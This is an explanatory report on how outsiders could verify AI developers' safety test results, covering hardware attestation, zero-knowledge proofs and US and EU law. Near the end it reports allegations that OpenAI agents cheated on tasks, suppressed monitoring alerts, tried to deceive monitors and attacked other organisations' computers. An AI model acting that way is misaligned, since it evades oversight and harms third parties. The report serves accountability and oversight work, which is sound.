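A small test could still go undetected. By the same formula, if only one record in a million were false, 3,200 checks would catch it about 0.3% of the time, and the auditor would need about three million checks for a 95% chance. The device is also only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody guards the building against secret connections, and they do not try to find undeclared computers elsewhere. They mainly aim to stop a company from getting the results of secret work out of the data centre. It is easier to keep in a trained model, which is a huge file, than a test result, which may be a single word.

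A sensor that can detect secret training on a chip would not single out a secret safety test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that one AI chip drew while it did various kinds of work. His system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of a small model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But a safety test is ordinary use of the chip, because the model reads prompts and writes answers just as it does for customers.

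*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that data centres keep a register of what their chips do, and that a verifier check it by rerunning some of the work. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a large, forbidden training run. A safety test uses far fewer chip-hours, so the register would have to be almost complete to show that none was left out. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of further research.

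They are more optimistic about interviews and whistleblowers, which already have a long record in other fields. The best evidence of a secret test may come from the person who ran it. A public log would make that account easier to check, because the employee could name the test and the date, and anyone with a copy of the log could check whether the run was recorded.

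## Can a test score be proved without revealing the model?

A log can contain an invented score, so outsiders need evidence that a particular model gave the answers behind the score. Developers who keep their models' weights secret won't hand them over to provide that evidence, and the evaluator needs to protect its test questions. Engineers have worked on two kinds of evidence that could avoid these disclosures: a signed statement from a chip that ran the test, and a mathematical proof attached to each answer.

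### Running the test in a sealed area of a chip

Many processors can run programs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used these environments to design an audit that hides the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer.

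The design relies on hardware attestation. When a sealed area starts up, the chip computes a hash of the software it loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key and compare the hash with that of the published software. The person checking can also supply a fresh random number for the chip to sign (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). This prevents anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one.

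An audit has four steps:

1. The sealed area starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and the software's hash.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this statement. The developer then uses the public key to encrypt its weights, the auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program, and both upload their files.
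3. The sealed area decrypts the files, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a second statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the test. The sealed area publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

The auditor has to encrypt the test again for each new sealed area, so the developer can't secretly run the test repeatedly and publish only the best score. The developer could still prepare the model using similar questions.

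The protocol continues after release. When a customer wants to use the model, a new sealed area fetches the signed statement from the log and hashes the model the developer has loaded. If the hash differs from that of the tested model, the sealed area shuts down. Otherwise, the customer receives each answer with a signed statement that links that answer to the question, the model and the test score.

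### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, the sealed areas offered by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), far smaller than the leading models. They compressed it to 4 bits per parameter to fit it into memory, then ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The table compares the sealed runs with unsealed ones. Speeds and prices are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

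| | Sealed processor | Unsealed processor, same number of cores | Unsealed graphics chip (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Compressed | Compressed | Uncompressed |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Sealing the processor slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues say the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU computing, but based on their own prices, that figure is for the unsealed processor. The sealed one cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

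The researchers expect an overhead as low as fivefold on GPUs with their own sealed areas, such as Nvidia's H100. They noted in 2025 that this technology could not yet spread a sealed model across several GPUs, as the largest models require.

The compressed model's general knowledge score was 7.5 percentage points below the full model's, partly because of the compression. In a test of dangerous abilities, an error in that direction would make the model look safer than it is. In an optional step of the protocol, a sealed area compresses the developer's full model and the chip signs a statement that the compressed model came from the full one, but this does not show that the two behave alike.

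Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, which in the prototype was AWS, the owner of the machines. Researchers have found several ways to attack sealed areas, such as inferring secrets from side effects of the computation or interfering with the memory. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation merely moves trust to the chip maker's keys and software, and that the method requires particular GPUs and does not work on Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, which some developers use.

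One remedy is to run the same audit on chips from several makers, so that people can choose which maker's signature to trust. However, this would put the weights and questions in several sealed areas, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both. The developer has the most to gain from tampering with the machine that runs the audit, so a verifier should prefer one in someone else's building.

Developers have their own reasons to improve this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. According to Bicakci, Microsoft already offers a language model that runs in a sealed area, with a published policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question).

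### Proving an answer with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer keep its weights secret without requiring outsiders to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then provides, with each answer, a proof that those weights produced it.

An old shortcut by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how to check a calculation faster than by repeating it, though it doesn't hide the numbers. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Working out A × B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications.

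To check the claim, pick a column of 1,000 random numbers, r. Multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r:

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million multiplications. If C is correct, the two sides always match. If even one entry in C is wrong, the chance that they match is at most one in a billion, provided that each random number can take a billion values and the arithmetic is of a suitable kind.

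Proof systems for AI use more elaborate versions of this idea. The developer must commit to its calculation before it knows the random numbers, or it could invent a false result that passes. The system therefore derives the random numbers from a hash of the commitments. To keep the weights secret, it also hides the values behind random masks chosen so that the check still works.

For years, zero-knowledge proofs were practical only for small models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed attaching these proofs to test scores, but the largest language-style models it demonstrated them on were small transformers. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

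Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, on November 2, 2026. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds. Because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and FlashProve needs to process only those.

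### A test of 500 questions

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second with one H100 and 24 processor cores. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is 18.78 MB and takes an ordinary processor about 17 seconds to check.

Suppose a verifier sends the developer 500 questions, and each question and its answer together fill the 1,024 tokens.

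| Task | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Making the proofs | 500 × 1,024 tokens ÷ 110 per second | 78 minutes |
| Storing them | 500 × 18.78 MB | 9.4 GB |
| Checking them one after another | 500 × 17 seconds | 2.4 hours |

The developer also needs about 39 minutes to prepare its commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. The verifier could probably finish much sooner than the time shown in the table. Each check takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, but only 21 seconds on a single thread. If 24 single-thread checks could run at once without slowing one another, all 500 would take about seven minutes.

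In Anthropic's comparison, FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time on average as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. At those rates, the 78 minutes of proving corresponds to about a minute of ordinary computing. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline covers only prompt processing, in which a model reads text. Writing text takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the multiple would be lower if the baseline included writing long answers.

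A developer can easily spend 78 minutes on one GPU proving a safety test result, but proving every answer it gives to customers would be much less practical.

### What FlashProve cannot yet do

The limit of 1,024 tokens rules out many important safety tests. It leaves room for a multiple-choice question and a short answer, but not for a long chain of thought or an attempt to break into a computer network. Longer texts would also take more computation per token, because the work of relating each token to earlier ones grows quickly with length. *Sable* (2026), which describes another proof system, notes that a model does relatively little of this work at 1,024 tokens.

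A company called Attestable, unrelated to *Attestable Audits*, reports a limit of 16,000 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company describes its results as early, and Infobae reports that it has not published its code.

Anthropic's technical report lists other limitations. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. The time it takes to make a proof might also reveal something about the weights. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, although in every test it agreed with a slower program whose security properties the researchers had proved. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and working code all match.

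FlashProve's most awkward restriction is that it can only prove the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which round slightly differently. A tiny difference can change one word of a reply, and then everything after it. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point version with what the whole-number version would have written. According to Ticong, none matched all the way through. An honest developer running its model in the usual way could therefore fail the check.

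FlashProve can apply a looser rule that accepts some departures from the model's top choice of word, but passing it does not show how the text was produced. Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the original floating-point calculation. Under its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. This is a serious weakness for safety tests, because forcing the first few words of a reply can turn a dangerous answer into a refusal. Song estimates that lowering this limit on replaced words to 10% would make proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also at an early stage, and a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

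FlashProve requires deterministic decoding, in which the same model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. This restriction helps in a safety test because a developer can't ask a question ten times and submit the safest answer. The developer could still try different prompts, unless the verifier fixes the exact wording.

### What a proven score leaves open

Both techniques can show that a specific set of weights produced specific answers, which is enough to catch an invented result. They differ in what else they can show.

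| | Sealed test | Proof for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| These weights gave these answers | Yes, if the sealed area is secure | Yes, for the whole-number version |
| The agreed scoring program produced the score | Yes | No |
| The developer never saw the questions | Yes | No |
| The public can check the result without seeing the questions | Yes | No |
| The developer hid no other results | No, but the auditor can count runs of its own test | No |
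| The test was hard enough | No | No |
| Customers get the same tools and safeguards | Only if these also run inside the sealed area | No |

Checking a FlashProve proof requires the question, the answer and the commitment. A verifier can't publish questions about dangerous viruses, so the public would still have to trust the verifier's account of those proofs. Someone also has to mark the answers. If another AI model marks them, the verifier would need proofs of that model's work too.

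A sealed test protects secret questions better because it reveals only the overall score. But if that score looks odd, outsiders can't examine the answers to find out why. The scoring program inside the sealed area may also contain a mistake, and the chip will sign the result anyway. Bicakci similarly points out that when AI is used to judge grant applications, attestation can show that the right model applied the right criteria, but not that it judged well.

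### Is the deployed model the one that was tested?

SecureBio had to take OpenAI's word that it was testing the version of GPT-5.6 Sol likely to launch. Either technique could let evaluators check this themselves by comparing the commitment published for the test with the one behind customers' answers. If the two match, the weights are the same. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) calls this use technically tractable and commercially valuable, partly because developers also want to know whether an insider has tampered with their models. Anthropic's list of uses for FlashProve includes letting outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one on offer.

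Matching weights would not be enough, however. If Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, a commitment to the weights can't distinguish them. A developer could also change the system prompt or reduce the amount of reasoning without touching the weights. Song wants developers to also commit to their hidden prompts and the rules for choosing each word. In his scheme, a filter that is itself a model would need a separate commitment, and no proof could show that information from an outside tool was true.

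In other cases the weights should differ. Evaluators often measure dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version, whose weights may not match those of the released model even when the developer is honest. A sealed area could produce one version from the other and sign a statement of how it did so. Schnabl and colleagues designed their preparation step for compression, but say it could also cover fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Evaluators would still have to judge whether results from one version apply to the other.

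### Adding a verifier with private access

A commitment is a string of characters that doesn't show which model it belongs to. Ticong notes that customers need to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. An embedded evaluator could vouch for the model by watching staff compute the commitment from the files they are about to release.

The evaluator should choose the questions only after the developer has published the commitment, so that the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a protocol for certifying a test of an auditor's choice, uses the same order. If the questions must stay secret even from the developer, the evaluator can use a sealed area. If the model is too large for one, or nobody trusts the chip maker, the evaluator can ask for proofs instead, but the developer will see the questions, so the evaluator would need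 new ones for the next model.

Once the score is verified, the evaluator can spend its limited time on what neither technique covers. It can read records of other runs, try stronger prompts, interview staff and test the safeguards. A second team could check the same proofs without entering the company if the first team shared the questions. That would guard against mistakes in recording the answers, but not against both teams misjudging what the answers mean.

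After release, a verifier could check the model without private access. FlashProve makes its proof after the model has replied, so the verifier could pose as an ordinary customer, collect answers and only then ask for proofs. If a developer secretly used another model for a share f of requests, n random checks would detect it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f were 1%, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of detecting the substitution. The checks could miss a substitution that affected only certain customers, since the verifier's accounts might not be among them.

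Spot checks would also limit the extra computation. If a developer had to prove one in every thousand requests, an overhead of 72 to 94 times would add only 7% to 9% to the computation used to process prompts. But for spot checks to work, either customers would have to use the whole-number version, which is slower to adopt, or a looser check would have to become reliable. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services, and it describes the published code as an unmaintained research artifact.

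## What does the law require, and what does it punish?

As of December 2026, the main laws on advanced AI require developers to publish their own account of their safety tests, but seldom require them to let outsiders check it. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation, and a bill in the US Congress would go further. Regulators can fine a developer for a false statement, but will find it harder to punish one for omitting a bad result.

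### What developers must publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it tests for and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer also has to publish a transparency report with each new model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), this report must give the results of the developer's risk assessments under its framework and disclose any involvement of outside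 evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

The duty covers assessments made under the framework, which the developer writes. So if employees try a test that the framework doesn't mention and the model fails it, SB 53 doesn't clearly require the company to report the failure.

Developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

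The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). The company's framework must explain how it handles risks from internal use, but SB 53 doesn't set how many assessments it must make. A company that tests less has less to send, the weakness that Matthews and Postlewaite found in rules that require disclosure but not testing.

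Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version largely follows California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, whereas California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports.

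The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate and limit the risks of the most capable general-purpose models they put on the market. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply another way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

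A company that follows the Code sends a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company publishes summaries only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive material, so the public may see much less of the test results than the AI Office does.

### When outsiders must check

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, but doesn't require an outside audit. The amended RAISE Act doesn't require one either, although New York's new office could examine companies itself.

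The EU Code is stricter. With two exceptions, its signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model that could pose a systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full risk assessment. To qualify, the company has to compare the two models' abilities and design, and know enough about the older one to do so. The exception saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself, using some of the private results that an outsider would want to check.

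The other exception applies if a company searches early for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The company can then go ahead without the evaluators, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few groups are qualified to do this work, so the exception could apply often.

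The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and this power doesn't depend on the Code. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer has no say over which experts the Commission appoints.

California, by contrast, is regulating auditors before it requires audits. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which makes an AI developer hire an auditor. The state assemblymember who wrote AB 1405 argued that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported.

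From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California will have to register with the state. The state plans to open the registry in 2027. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the conditions:

- Auditors can't have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement.
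- They can't evaluate their own earlier work.
- They can't assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the past 12 months.
- Their reports have to describe the audit's limitations, and they have to keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The 12-month rule is a form of cooling-off period, which Apollo Research's published norms lack. The rule doesn't stop an auditor from taking a job at the client afterwards.

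A covered audit is an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. It could include a check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework. It might not include a study like METR's of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, because no state law required Anthropic to control that.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials, called independent verification organisations. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the scheme and to ask experts whether these organisations should work inside the leading developers' offices. Newsom also signed a law on September 10 that makes independent audits compulsory in a narrower field, the child safety of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

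### Penalties for false and missing statements

SB 53 bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to the reports the law requires.

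The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that makes a false statement, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Since a large developer has revenue above $500 million, one maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The law exempts false statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The legislature added this exemption while revising the bill, and also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

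Suppose a developer runs ten versions of a test, its model fails three, and it publishes only the seven passes. If all ten were assessments under its framework, the developer has left out required results, and the state could seek a fine. If the three failures came from informal experiments, the state would have to show that publishing only the passes was misleading. If the developer published nothing about the informal tests, there might be no statement to punish.

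New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements and missing reports. The maximum fine under the amended RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

European fines can be far larger. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A company that leaves out a bad result can therefore be fined for the omission alone, but only if the Commission knew enough to ask for all results of that kind.

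Employees can tell regulators what to ask about, and SB 53 protects those who work on the risk of serious incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Earlier versions of the bill would have protected contractors too, but the committee analysis shows that legislators removed that protection.

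SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report. An employee who told METR about a hidden test result would have no clear protection under the law, while one who told the attorney general would. This gap is odd, since the law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, and it could matter in disputes like the one over the dismissals at OpenAI.

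### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill to regulate the same companies. It would create three groups of developers, with duties that increase with size.

| Group | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish test results under the company's framework, if it has one, and report serious incidents |
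| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Also hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework, while the verification organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough. If a framework required only one easy test, a company could run it and pass the yearly audit but still fail the verification organisation's assessment.

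Reviewers would have much broader access than under most of the agreements that developers and evaluators signed in autumn 2026. Both kinds of reviewer could see unredacted records and talk to staff, as far as reasonably necessary. The developer could impose security rules, such as making the yearly auditor work on its premises or limiting the notes the auditor takes. A verification organisation would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before officials saw it. The assessment would include models that the developer used only internally.

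Developers could redact the public version. But if officials thought a redaction excessive, an under secretary of commerce could read the full text and decide whether it was justified. Neither METR's agreement with Anthropic nor Transluce's with OpenAI provides for an outside judge of this kind.

The bill would also make a developer's published report easier to check. The report would have to include the results of each catastrophic risk assessment the developer made under its framework, and the developer would have to send the government an unredacted copy. The developer couldn't knowingly include an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" about any subject the report has to cover. That wording seems to cover a report that misleads by omission even though each statement in it is accurate. But the government would have to prove that the developer acted knowingly, and the ban covers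 only the required report, so it is narrower than California's.

Fines would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. If a court decided that a false report was a continuing violation, leaving it online for 90 days could cost the developer up to $90 million. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan adds that breaking an emergency order to stop using a dangerous model could cost up to $10 million a day, and that doing so wilfully would be a crime.

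In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), Jim Germer calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight starts too late if companies don't keep records as events happen. The bill would make developers keep redacted material and audit reports for years, but its reporting rules don't require a log of every test.

The bill has not become law. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Energy and Commerce first. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

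The main dispute has been over state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors aimed this at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of November 29, she had not released the full text.

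*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits about AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

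### Certificates and legal protection

The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both draw on a proposal for licensing private verifiers. In its basic form, a government sets the outcome developers must achieve, such as keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, and licenses private organisations to work out how to test for it. A developer hires one of these verifiers, and if the developer passes, it receives a certificate and some protection from lawsuits. The government can revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe.

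Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can write rules. Competing verifiers could improve their tests without waiting for a new law. Legal protection would give developers a reason to join voluntarily, and a careful company would know in advance how to reduce its legal risk.

The certificate's value depends on how much protection it gives. Suppose a certified model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer for carelessness, then discovers that the developer had hidden a test in which the model's safeguards failed.

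| Effect of the certificate | What it means for the hospital | What the hidden test could change |
|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbour | It can't win a claim of the protected kind | Nothing, unless the law makes an exception for fraud or similar misconduct |
| Rebuttable presumption of due care | The court assumes that the developer was careful until the hospital produces enough evidence to the contrary | It could overturn the presumption |
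| Relevant evidence only | The hospital has to prove carelessness in the usual way, and the court considers the certificate | The court weighs it against the certificate |

A person who sues for carelessness normally has to prove it, so a rebuttable presumption mainly raises the amount of evidence needed. That can still decide a case, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A full safe harbour is much stronger, because it would protect a developer even if the verifier had made a mistake.

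An early version of SB 813 offered certified developers protection in injury suits. The law that Newsom signed gives them only weak protection. According to Mondaq's account of the auditing laws, an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by the company's model. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear, but that courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

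The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no protection for developers from injury suits, and the July version keeps generally applicable laws in force. The bill does protect verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in property because a verifier lied would therefore have no claim against it. Victims who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed its legal duties couldn't be found guilty of wilful misconduct.

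Some protection from liability is reasonable, because a small nonprofit couldn't afford to assess a leading developer if one mistake could make it liable for a billion-dollar disaster. But Fathom praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable, and the bill's main tool for doing so is the power to take away their licences. The bill also forbids verifiers from knowingly making false statements, but the section that fines developers for misleading the government sets no fines for verifiers.

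Weil raises the main objection to the whole model, which is that the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. Legal protection makes this problem more serious, because a lenient verifier's certificate could have the same effect in court as a strict one's. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they're independent of the AI industry and to report their funding, but it wouldn't assign verifiers to developers the way Gujarat's regulator assigns auditors to factories.

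The bill's standard would also leave verifiers a lot of discretion. Under it, the risk from a model is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result but disagree about the benefits of a model that might help people cure diseases or create a new one. This makes it hard for the government to tell whether a verifier approved a model because it was lenient or because it honestly expected large benefits.

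*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, argues that if only a few organisations qualify as verifiers, delays in getting an assessment could keep newer companies out of the market. It acknowledges that the requirement would at first apply only to the very largest developers. It also reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits aren't enough and wants mandatory government reviews of the most advanced models. OpenAI, which would have to hire one of the verifiers, supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

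### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Older laws apply to safety claims. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is that it created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community, by developing and testing dangerous models. Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society.

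In the first claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled consumers and the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He contrasts them with models that allegedly cheat on tasks, try to deceive their monitors and attack other organisations' computers. He also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent.

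As the Associated Press reports it, the state's claim challenges OpenAI's general promises, not a particular test score. That may make it harder to prove. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is vague, and a company can sincerely believe it and still have a bad accident. A specific promise, such as a description of how well the company isolates its tests, is easier to compare with what happened. But the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, because under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public.

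Much of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. The complaint says the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts reported losses of control, not confirmed attacks on other organisations. Bonta also cites OpenAI's announcement that some of its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

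OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the incident, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already called the break-in a "warning shot".

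Bonta's claim depends partly on what OpenAI told people before the break-in and what it knew at the time, so the amount it published afterwards doesn't settle the case. But a company that finds a problem through its own tests and then discloses it has not necessarily lied about it earlier.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The total could be small or very large, depending on whether the court counts each misleading statement, or each person who received it, as a separate violation.

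### When a developer sells shares

A company that offers shares to the American public has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. Investors can sue over its contents, so a safety claim there carries legal risks that the same claim in a system card may not.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement about a material fact, or leaves out a material fact that the company had to include or that readers needed in order not to be misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and the company can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can use that defence, which gives them a reason to question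 the company's safety claims before they sign.

This law can therefore punish some omissions that SB 53 might miss. A developer that told investors its model had passed seven safety tests, but left out three failures, would have told a half-truth. Complete silence is harder to punish, because the Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't sue over it under the part of the main anti-fraud rule that deals with false statements. But section 11 can still apply if other rules required the company to disclose the information, and a registration statement has to describe the main risks of investing.

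Many safety claims are opinions, such as "the risk of sabotage is very low". The Supreme Court dealt with opinions in registration statements in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). An opinion can be misleading if the company didn't really hold it or left out important facts about how it reached it, but turning out to be wrong doesn't automatically make it unlawful. A developer that called a risk very low without mentioning that its own safety team disagreed, or that it had hardly tested for the risk, could be liable even if no disaster followed.

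Anthropic told investors in an amended S-1 on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had published its estimate of the company's acceleration five days before the filing.

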